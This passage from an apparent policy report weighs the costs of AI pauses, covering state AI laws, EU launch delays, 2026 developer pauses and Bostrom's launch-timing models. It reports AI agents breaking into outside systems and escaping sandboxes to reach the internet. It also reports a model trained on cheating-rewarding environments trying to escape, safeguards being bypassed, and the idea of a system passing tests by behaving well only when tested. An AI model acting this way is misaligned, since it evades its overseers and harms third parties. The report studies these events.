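Small firms are mostly exempt. Reaching the laws' threshold of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million on Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed and rented at $2 an hour, though newer chips reduce this. A start-up that adapts someone else's frontier model also seems to fall outside the American laws, because a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, warned in December that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses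 most and could drive some services out of a state. But his example, reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), was a conflict between age checks and privacy rules, which the frontier laws don't cover.

The American laws give developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the same duties as other developers, and they treat publishing the weights as releasing the model. In Europe, these developers are exempt from some documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. A duty to shut down a model would be much harder for them to meet, since they can't recall the copies. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that early proposals in California included a "kill switch" requirement for certain AI, which SB 53 leaves out.

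### Late launches in Europe

Critics can point to products that reached Europeans months after everyone else. Apple and Meta have both blamed regulation for such delays.

| Product | First launch elsewhere | EU launch | Gap | Law the company blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threads, Meta's social network | July 2023 | December 2023 | 5 months | Competition law |
| Meta AI, a chatbot | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Privacy law |
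| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Competition law |
| Live Translation on Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 months | Competition law |

The AI Act can't have been the direct cause of the first three gaps, because its duties for general-purpose models didn't begin until August 2025. Apple blamed its delay on the Digital Markets Act, which makes dominant platforms open some of their features to rivals. The Mac release supports that explanation. The Digital Markets Act covered Apple's phone software but not its desktop software, and Europeans could use Apple Intelligence on Macs from the start. If AI rules had been the obstacle, Apple would have had to hold back both.

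Part of the iPhone delay might have happened without regulation. Apple Intelligence worked only in English at first, and French, German, Italian and Spanish arrived in the same update that brought Apple Intelligence to European iPhones. Apple was also fighting the Commission over the competition rules, so it had a reason to let customers blame those rules for the delay.

The obstacle for Meta's chatbot was privacy law. In June 2024, the Irish data protection regulator asked Meta not to train its models on Europeans' public posts, and Meta said it couldn't launch the chatbot in Europe without that data. The 18-month gap is measured from the release of a test version available only in the United States. The gap is 11 months if measured from April 2024, when Meta launched the chatbot in more than a dozen other countries.

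Meta's open-weight vision models are a better example for critics. From September 2024, Meta refused to license them to companies based in the EU, complaining of an unpredictable regulatory environment there. An EU hospital couldn't legally build its own tool on them, though it could use a competitor's models.

Safety advocates can fairly say that AI safety laws caused none of these delays, but critics can reasonably reply that how the delays arose matters more than which law caused them. Meta held its products back because it didn't know how regulators would apply a privacy law written before chatbots existed, and a vague duty to reduce "systemic risk" could create the same uncertainty. The gaps in the table, which range from three to 18 months, are far longer than any delay the frontier laws require.

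### Will the laws stay this light?

Advocates of the frontier laws say the laws require little. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks* quotes Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, as saying that assessing catastrophic risks and reporting incidents "isn't a burden on innovation". The legal texts support his claim as far as release delays are concerned.

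Critics worry more about losses that occur before any release. A company might decide not to train a large model, or might keep its training compute just under 10^26 operations. At 1.6% of revenue, the rules give a large developer little reason to do either, but fear of stricter rules later might give it one. Critics also point to the number of laws. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. The burden on frontier developers grows more slowly than the number of laws, because New York and Illinois largely copied California, and a framework detailed enough for New York could probably satisfy all three states.

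Proponents of the graveyard argument have their best case in the tendency of rules to tighten over time. An early draft of California's SB 53 required yearly audits from 2030, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The final law dropped the audits, but Illinois then adopted them, starting in 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) suggests that regulation may be moving from disclosure to outside verification. New York's regulator can write further rules, and California reviews its definitions every year. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think the states may move faster than Congress after the Democrats' victories in November.

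Congress could block state AI safety laws, but it hadn't done so by the end of November. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, but its Democratic sponsor now wants to allow stricter state laws.

But lawmakers have also loosened rules. New York removed its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, and the White House cut its review from 90 days to 30. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a lighter one in May. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a bill much like SB 53 died in Utah's state senate after the White House called it "unfixable". The record so far therefore doesn't show the steady tightening critics fear, but it covers only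 a couple of years and doesn't include an AI accident that shocked the public as thalidomide did in 1962.

Better data could settle much of this dispute. SB 53 already requires developers to publish each model's release date. If they also published when training ended, when outside testing started and finished, and when the model was otherwise ready, anyone could calculate the delay. Researchers could also compare the gaps between models' US and European release dates before and after August 2026.

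Projects that nobody starts are harder to count. Peltzman predicted how many new drugs would have appeared without the 1962 law, but he had a fairly stable industry and 15 years of earlier data. AI changes too fast for a similar prediction. Researchers could instead look for companies clustering just below the thresholds. If many developers stopped training at nine tenths of 10^26 operations, or split up their businesses to stay under $500 million in revenue, critics would have good evidence that the laws discourage work. If developers passed both thresholds without slowing down, any deterrent effect would have to come from fear of future laws, which companies might mention when they tell investors about cancelled models.

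## Pauses that AI developers have imposed on themselves

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back their own models for longer than any AI safety law requires. In most cases a model had become too good at hacking, or the company's agents had broken into other organisations' computers. These slowdowns are the closest thing to a direct observation of what is lost during a pause.

| Slowdown | Trigger | What stopped | What went on | Length |
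|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Its hacking ability | General release | Use by selected partners, work on later models | About four months from February |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | US government order | All customer access | Older models | 19 days, to 1 July |
| Latest models (OpenAI) | Attack on Hugging Face | Some reinforcement learning | Smaller-scale training | Two weeks |
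| Largest planned run (OpenAI) | The same attack, then Astra's hacking ability | The run itself | Smaller-scale training and tests | Until 28 August |
| Training environments (Anthropic) | Break-ins at three organisations | The higher-risk environments | Other training | Several weeks |
| Most capable models (OpenAI) | An agent reached the internet | Training and internal use | Security tests | 11 days, to 1 October |
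| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Unauthorised behaviour | Public release | Existing models | No end date reported |
| Next model (Anthropic) | A higher safety standard | Start of pretraining | Small-scale research | At least six weeks, to January |

### What each company halted

The longest delay involved a finished model, Mythos. In early April, Anthropic said it would not release Mythos to the public because of its hacking ability, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*. On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

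The US government forced the next interruption. Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards, which let them use the model to find software flaws. Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

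Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it cut off everyone. According to Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026), the company objected that applying the same standard to the whole industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that the company left the model unchanged and added a filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported trick in more than 99% of tests.

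OpenAI's first pause began after it discovered on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It temporarily shut down the service in which its models run code during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release. On 7 August, OpenAI set stricter rules for its Astra model after early evidence that it could attack well-defended systems. The largest planned training run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). If the pause on that run began on 20 July, it lasted 39 days.

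Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) over the same summer, and most training had resumed by the end of August. An earlier freeze may have done more good. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in April the company stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of them, including some that rewarded cheating.

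To see what such faults do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its sandbox, a sealed-off computer system, and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic ran this test itself, but the result suggests that a month's work can remove a concrete danger.

OpenAI ended its September pause and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research systems. The agents escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet through flaws that the company then repaired. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety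 group, found further weaknesses, but they hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes for them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Anthropic's delay of its next model is the only one of these pauses that the developer says was not a response to an incident or a dangerous ability. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January and will wait longer if its safety work isn't ready. It has reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow. UNN's *Anthropic took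 a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

Amodei had objected to the six-month pause proposed in 2023 on the grounds that nobody could have said what to do with the time. In 2026 the companies could say how they would use a pause, at least for security. Sealing sandboxes could also lower extinction risk if the danger comes from models that escape during training, but not if it comes from models that everyone trusts.

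### How much two weeks costs

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one score. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, or one point every 26 days. For comparison, GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra scores 167. Two weeks without any progress would leave the best score about half a point lower than it would otherwise have been, and six weeks would leave it about 1.6 points lower. The index doesn't measure how useful a model is to medicine, so nobody can convert those points into a number of cures.

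The break-even calculation gives a rough upper limit on the lives lost to a delay. If AI would prevent 1% of deaths and the pass-through is 1, each day of delay leads to about 1,700 deaths, or 19,000 for OpenAI's 11 days, 24,000 for two weeks and 71,000 for six weeks. A cut in extinction risk of about 1 in 350,000 would offset the deaths from a two-week delay, and a cut of about 1 in 116,000 would offset those from a six-week delay.

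Those tolls assume that the whole frontier stops. When one company stops, its rivals carry on, and the public loses at most the company's lead:

Delay to the public = length of the pause or the company's lead, whichever is shorter

When one company withholds a model, people wait only until a rival releases something as good, so the company's lead limits the delay. If it leads by three months and withholds a model for four, people wait about three months. If it has no lead, they don't wait at all. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The lead no longer limits the delay when rivals slow down together, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for part of the summer.

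A company also loses less from a pause when it can use its chips for something else. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after the stricter rules of 7 August, the computing power that Astra-class models used for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%. Use by other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the computing power measured, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

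Research may have suffered even though the chips stayed in use, since the researchers presumably had a reason for preferring Astra. OpenAI says that the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the burden continues after the pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

### Shortages of chips and electricity

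Supply shortages also delay AI companies, apart from any pause chosen for safety. In October 2025, SK Hynix, a leading maker of the memory used in AI chips, said it had already sold its planned output for 2026. A month later, Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he had chips he couldn't plug in because there weren't enough buildings with power. In Virginia, the utility Dominion Energy warned in 2024 that the largest data centres could wait up to seven years for a grid connection.

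A shortage of computing power can be compared with a pause by converting it into a delay. Suppose a company plans to double its computing power every six months. If a shortage leaves it with 10% less than planned, it reaches each level about four weeks late, which is twice the length of OpenAI's reinforcement-learning halt. A 20% shortfall delays it by a little over eight weeks. The company's models may be delayed by less than its computing power.

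Shortages can slow AI by as much as the 2026 pauses did, and because they affect many companies at once, rivals are less able to make up the lost progress. Opponents of pauses can fairly reply that one delay doesn't excuse another, but a pause during a shortage doesn't always add to the total delay. A company that stops training while it waits for a data centre to get power may lose little time, just as finishing a drug late doesn't delay its trials if they couldn't have started sooner anyway.

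### Overhang and catching up

A pause may also cost less than its length because companies can catch up. While training is stopped, they go on buying chips and researchers go on finding better methods, and the first model after the restart can use both at once. This store of unused hardware and methods is called an overhang. If the company works faster than usual after the restart:

Time to catch up = length of pause ÷ (pace after the restart − 1)

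A company that stops for two weeks and then works at 1.2 times its usual pace is back on schedule ten weeks after resuming. Over those twelve weeks, it is one week late on average. The death tolls above are instead based on the company staying two weeks late permanently.

Critics of pauses think that the computing power that builds up during a pause makes the restart more dangerous. Sam Altman argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that starting sooner would probably make progress more gradual, because less unused computing power would have built up. If a company that doubles its computing power every six months halts training for a year but keeps installing chips, its next model can use four times as much computing power as its last. Without the halt, the company would have built a model of intermediate size and found that model's faults before going further.

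The overhang objection is serious for long pauses, but it weakens the graveyard argument. If the overhang is large, companies soon catch up and the delay causes few deaths. If it is small, patients wait for the full length of the pause, but capabilities don't jump much when development restarts. Critics therefore can't count both the full death toll and the full danger of the restart against the same pause. Safety advocates face a similar limit, because if companies quickly catch up, the pause postpones dangerous models by less than its length. They still gain the weeks of safety research, and governments could shrink the overhang by restricting chip purchases as well as training.

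The release of GPT-6 Astra can't show how quickly OpenAI's work recovered after the company held back its largest planned training run, because that run was for future versions of Astra. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting the run. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the released model came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips.

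Astra scored about two points higher than a rise of 14 points a year from GPT-5 would give. So the trend shows no visible slowdown from the summer's delays, although nobody knows what Astra would have scored, or when it would have come out, without them. A loss of half a point would be hard to see anyway.

The cases also provide little evidence about dangerous restarts. An OpenAI model did reach the internet about three weeks after the large run restarted, but this happened through a configuration error, and no one has linked it to a sudden jump in ability. The episode better supports the worry that companies restart too early, since agents were still finding ways out of OpenAI's sandboxes in the second pause, after weeks of repairs in the first. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that pacing means taking "enough time"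 to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that is. Axios warns that market pressure will help determine how long companies take.

### What outsiders can check

Most of the evidence on these pauses comes from the companies that paused. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see when it starts. The blogger still believes the schedule changed, because Anthropic mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow the company relative to its competitors. Anthropic's shares nevertheless rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though index funds had to buy them that day.

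Anthropic also kept releasing products. It has now paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but it had released updates to Fable and Mythos three weeks before announcing the pause. Companies that choose what to stop will tend to stop the work they can most easily do without. A halt that governments imposed on every developer, leaving users no other models to switch to, would probably do more harm per week than these pauses did.

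No published study has measured the medical or scientific work that the pauses prevented. The suspension of Fable 5 is a poor natural experiment, even though every customer lost the model on the same day. It had been on sale for only three days, so hardly any laboratory can have come to depend on it, and Claude Opus 4.8 was still available. Mythos stayed out of reach for much longer, but to measure that loss, researchers would have to guess what biologists would have done with a model they had never used.

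## Models that weigh delay against extinction for people alive today

The pauses of 2026 lasted from 11 days to several months. Bostrom has tried to calculate how long a pause should last for the sake of people alive today. His paper is the most developed form of the invisible graveyard argument, because he counts both the people who would die during a pause and the people AI might kill, and he allows for safety research to lower the risk in the meantime.

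### The surgery analogy

Bostrom argues that building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans in almost every field) is unlike Russian roulette, a comparison made by some writers who fear AI. Someone who declines to play roulette is safe, whereas people who decline superintelligence go on dying of age and illness. He compares humanity instead to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient faces a small daily risk of a fatal heart attack and can expect to live for several more months. The operation could kill him at once, but if it succeeds, he gains many healthy years. He could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, at the risk of dying first. In the models, the heart disease represents ordinary mortality, and the surgeon's training represents safety research.

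A real surgical patient decides for himself, and Häggström has objected that nobody has asked the world's population for its consent. The patient's family also survives a failed operation, while human extinction would leave no descendants. The models omit this second difference because Bostrom takes the person-affecting view, which excludes future people. He left the impersonal view for later work that he says he may never do. When he took that view in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered extinction risk.

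### Launch now or never

The simplest model has two options, to launch superintelligence immediately or never to launch it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average, which Bostrom gets by comparing global life expectancy (roughly 73) with the median age (a little over 30) and rounding. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when:

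(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

The expected number of years is more than 40 for any risk below 97%. At a risk of 90%, for example, each person would have a one in ten chance of 1,400 years, or 140 years in expectation, which is 3.5 times as long as 40.

The threshold falls steeply if superintelligence adds less. If it raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, launching would be worthwhile at risks below 33%. Bostrom also allows life after the launch to be better as well as longer:

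Highest risk worth taking = 1 − (*q*0 × *m*1) ÷ (*q*1 × *m*0)

Here *m*0 and *m*1 are the hazard rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*0 and *q*1 are the quality of life before and after. If life became twice as good, the threshold would rise from 33% to 67% in the 60-year case and from 97.1% to 98.6% in the 1,400-year case.

### When to stop waiting

The next model allows a launch at any time, rather than only now or never. In this model, the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances. Forty years of remaining life correspond to a hazard rate *m*0 of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and 1,400 years to an *m*1 of 1/1,400.

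Suppose the risk is now *p* and falls at a continuous rate *k* (a fall of 10% a year makes *k* about 0.105). Waiting a little longer changes life expectancy in three ways, measured here in years of life per person for each year of waiting:

- Safety research lowers the risk, which gives people a better chance of the 1,400 years. The gain is *kp* ÷ *m*1.
- People live through the wait itself, and still have 1,400 years ahead of them if the launch succeeds. The gain is 1.
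- Some people die before the launch and lose their chance of the 1,400 years. The loss is *m*0 × (1 − *p*) ÷ *m*1.

It pays to wait as long as the gains exceed the loss. After multiplying everything by *m*1, they balance when *kp* + *m*1 = *m*0 × (1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives the stopping rule:

Launch when the risk has fallen to (*m*0 − *m*1) ÷ (*m*0 + *k*)

If the risk of extinction from launching starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, waiting initially adds about 75 years of life expectancy per year of delay, while deaths before the launch subtract only 17.5. When the risk reaches 18.6%, the gain and the loss are both about 28.5 years, and people should launch. This takes 9.4 years, which matches both the formula in Bostrom's appendix and his table of results. The wait raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, although 21% of the people in the model die before the launch.

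These are the best waiting times for a selection of starting risks:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 0.1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 58 years |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 16 years |
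| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

Long waits require a high starting risk and slow but real progress on safety. If research removes 90% of the risk each year, people soon have little left to wait for. If it removes 0.1%, they would mostly die before the launch became much safer. (For a 95% risk falling by 1% a year, the table in Bostrom's LessWrong version says 14.3 years, but a reader who recreated it found that the formula gives about 31.4.)

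The model exaggerates how many people would die during a short wait because it gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, whatever their age. Its hazard rate of 2.5% a year would mean more than 200 million deaths annually, while the real figure is about 62 million, or 0.75% of the population. People have roughly 40 years left on average, but most of them will die towards the end of that period.

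With the real death rate in the stopping rule, the threshold for launching falls from 19% to 6% in the example with a starting risk of 50%, and the wait grows from 9.4 years to about 20. With a starting risk of 20%, the wait grows from 8 months to about 11 years. The best answer lies between the two versions, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

The same correction explains why Bostrom's model requires a larger reduction in risk to justify a short delay than the simple break-even calculation does. In that calculation, a one-year delay had to reduce the risk by 0.75 percentage points. If the current risk is 10%, the reduction needed in his model is about two percentage points, or about 0.6 with the real death rate.

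### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

The stopping rule gives a year of life in the thirty-first century the same weight as next year. Many people care less about benefits the later they come, and Bostrom's medium case uses a discount rate of 3% a year. At that rate, the 40 years are worth about 18 years of life today, and the 1,400 years are worth only about 33. The threshold for launching now instead of never drops from 97%, the best-known number in the paper, to 44%.

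The table adds Bostrom's refinements one at a time to the example in which the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Effect on the launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | Later | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | Earlier | 6.7 years |
| Risk aversion (gamma = 0.26) | Later | 8.4 years |

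A higher discount rate can delay the launch or bring it forward, depending on how good life would be afterwards. If life would be no better than now, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5. If it would be twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because impatient people want the better life soon.

Making life after the launch even better has a limited effect on how long to wait, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it. Even if that life were infinitely good, someone with a 3% discount rate should wait about three and a half years in this example.

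Bostrom's model represents risk aversion with gamma, which sets how fast extra years lose value. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. His gamma of 0.26, taken from studies of how people value length of life, represents mild risk aversion. Someone with that gamma would refuse the coin flip but accept a 40% chance of immediate death for a 60% chance of twice as many years (after discounting). Someone who finds that gamble reckless would use a higher gamma and wait longer to launch. In the example, people with a gamma of 0.26 launch at a risk of about 21%.

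### Moving fast, then pausing

In reality, safety research won't advance at a constant rate. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once developers have a system they could launch, because researchers can then study the real thing and use it to help with their work. Later the easy problems run out. He gives each phase its own rate:

| Phase | Length | Yearly fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before the system exists | 0 to 20 years | 5% or 10% |
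| First months with the system | 0.3 years | 70% |
| The following year | 1 year | 25% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| Fundamental research | No end | 2% |

If the system is five years away, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until it arrives, the best pause after arrival is 1.3 years, which cuts the risk from 39% to 20%. The best pause is about nine months for a starting risk of 20%, and 5.7 years for a starting risk of 99%.

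Many of his results are 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the same points at which he assumed progress slows. The finding that pauses should be short therefore comes largely from his guess about when the burst of progress ends. Someone as pessimistic as Lifland would assume much slower progress in those rows. Anthropic's month-long search for faults in its training environments somewhat supports the idea of a burst, but repairing known environments may be much easier than aligning a system smarter than the people working on it.

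Bostrom then lets people shorten the five years before the system exists. With a starting risk of 50%, they should skip all five years, build the system at once and pause for 1.3 years before launching it. They would launch at a risk of 26% instead of 20%, but 3.7 years earlier than the default date. Bostrom summarizes this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At a starting risk of 80% or more, they shouldn't hurry at all.

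The advice to hurry has weaker support than the advice to pause. In the model, skipping five years of preparation loses only the 5% a year by which research would have reduced the risk, and the burst of research after the system arrives is just as productive. But researchers who had spent those years building tools and theories might get much more out of their first months with the system. Racing could also make developers careless, which would raise the risk directly. Bostrom thinks that decision-makers may have little influence over when the system arrives, and more over how long they pause.

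The best pause also depends on ordinary death rates. If AI just short of superintelligence led to new weapons or a major war, waiting would be more dangerous and the pause should be shorter. If anti-ageing treatments arrived before superintelligence, the pause should be longer. In the five-year example with a 50% starting risk, cutting mortality to one death per 1,400 people a year when the system arrives lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. With a starting risk of 80% and a discount rate of 1.5%, the best pause becomes 22 years.

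### Letting tests decide

In the models so far, people know the risk exactly. In another version, Bostrom has them start with seven possible values for the risk, from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. They run a test each time research cuts the risk by a further fifth, and a system with a 20% risk fails the test 20% of the time. After each result, they update their estimate and decide whether to launch or keep working.

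These tests pick out terrible systems but can't easily separate fairly safe ones from moderately dangerous ones. A system with a 5% risk passes 95% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so a single pass is weak evidence about which one people have.

Testing can lengthen or shorten the pause. When the system is five years away and progress beforehand is slow, testing raises the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In a case where the system already exists, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are better off with testing in both cases because they launch early when the results are good and wait when the results are bad.

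This is an argument for a pause that ends when the evidence is good enough, rather than on a preset date. The argument works only if the people in charge act on bad results, as Bostrom stresses. It also relies on dangerous systems failing tests at the assumed rate, but a system that recognised the tests and behaved well until its launch would pass them all.

### Priority for the old, the sick and the poor

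The best launch date differs from person to person. In the basic model, with a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with ten years left to live should want to launch after about four months, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait almost 13 years. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose and more to gain than people who are comfortable.

Many ethicists and some policy analysts think that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone worse off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick may not live long enough for a safer one. People in poor countries also have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

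The conclusion depends on who counts as worse off. If it is people with few years left, the old get priority and the launch should come sooner. If it is people who have had fewer years so far, the young get priority. Bostrom rejects the second view with the case of a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old who will each die at thirty without a drug, when there is only one dose. He thinks the ten-year-old has no stronger claim to it.

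Bostrom also considers the idea that a life is complete at about seventy, after which extra years add little. On that view, the young stand to lose the most from a failed launch and the old gain little from a successful one, so people should wait significantly longer. He replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might end. He cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty or over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would gamble their grandchildren's lives to extend their own. Bostrom accepts that many of them would want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but answers that the young might want to hurry for their parents' sake.

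### How a pause could go wrong

A model can set the launch date as if by turning a knob, but governments and companies can't. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits:

- **Bad timing.** A pause comes too early, looks pointless, and makes people less willing to pause when it would help. Or nobody heeds the warnings, no catastrophe follows, and those who gave them lose credibility.
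- **Bad rules.** Companies spend their effort on paperwork that slows useful products and leaves the real dangers alone.
- **Displacement.** Work moves to less careful developers, to secret projects or to the military, which an exemption for national security would encourage.
- **Conflict.** Countries compete harder once they see how much the technology matters, or accuse each other of breaking an agreement. Campaigners turn to violence, or AI companies unite against safety researchers.
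- **Exposure.** The world spends longer with dangers that more advanced AI could have helped to control, while a weaker economy makes people more hostile to each other.
- **A bad restart.** The overhang from the pause makes AI advance in a dangerous leap.
- **No restart.** The pause becomes permanent, or the system built to enforce it leads towards totalitarian government.

Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of the dangers on his list are, so the list can't show that a pause would do more harm than good. Several of the dangers also make others less likely. A pause that developers easily evade is unlikely to become a permanent worldwide ban, while enforcement strict enough to prevent evasion increases the danger of a police state. Bostrom adds that even a failed campaign could do good, for instance by attracting money to safety research.

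He finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive. It needs no new authority, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up, which at present would take only months. A moratorium imposed by one government could last longer but might push the work into the military. An international ban could prevent that if inspectors could verify it, but it has the greatest risk of becoming permanent. He sees more promise in a limited deal in which the United States and China both stop large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

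### The 1,400 years and the alternatives

Bostrom assumes the 1,400 years and doesn't show that superintelligence could deliver them. He considers the number conservative because it leaves out further progress against accidents and infections. Once the gain is that large, its exact size hardly affects the timing. Replacing 1,400 years with a million raises the stopping threshold in the main example only from 18.6% to 19.2%.

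The results change considerably if the gain is much smaller. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the threshold would be about 6%, and people who began with a risk of 50% should wait almost 20 years. The model also assumes that every survivor benefits from the day of the launch, although some people might get the new treatments late or never.

Readers on LessWrong complained that Bostrom barely models life extension without superintelligence. He calculates what would happen if mortality collapsed but never estimates how likely that is over the next few decades, so it has no effect on his main results. Bostrom replied in the discussion under the paper that longevity medicine had progressed slowly, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he took as another reason to pause late instead of early.

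Some readers also proposed cryonics, which means preserving people's bodies or brains after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. If it works, people who die during a pause could still benefit from superintelligence. Bostrom thinks there is a fair chance that current methods preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone uses them, so cryonics would save very few of those who die during a pause.

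### Would anyone accept a 97% risk?

Many readers think a model must be wrong if it implies that a 96% chance of killing everyone is worth taking. Bostrom answers that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, and that he is working out what follows from one part of a more complicated ethics. He also disclaims any policy recommendation. But he invites misunderstanding by titling the table that contains the 97% figure "Acceptable AI-risk".

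The figure also comes from comparing launching at once with never launching, a choice that no government faces. In the timing model without discounting, people who faced a 96% risk should wait even if research lowered that risk by only 0.1% a year.

Bostrom adds in a note that the risk can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die, which makes the problem worse. On that reading, the simple model would count a launch as an improvement even if it were certain to kill 96% of people and give the other 4% their 1,400 years, since the average would rise from 40 years to 56. Few people who might accept a gamble with everyone's life would accept that bargain, but the model can't distinguish between the two because it only adds up life years.

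Critics also point out that some outcomes could be worse than death. One fears that a few powerful people could control superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's model gives a failed launch a value of zero, so it can't represent centuries of misery. Including such outcomes would lower every threshold by an amount that depends on how likely and how bad they are.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, expected people to cite Bostrom's paper in support of acceleration in general, but that would be a misreading. Bostrom gives results for 49 combinations of starting risk and safety progress, accounting for discounting, better lives and moderate risk aversion. Launching immediately is best in only 12 of them. Waiting is best in 34, though in two of these only for days, and never launching is best in three. An immediate launch is best mainly when the risk is already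 low or when research can't reduce it by much. Even when Bostrom recommends developing the capability quickly, he usually recommends pausing before using it.

### Leaving out future people

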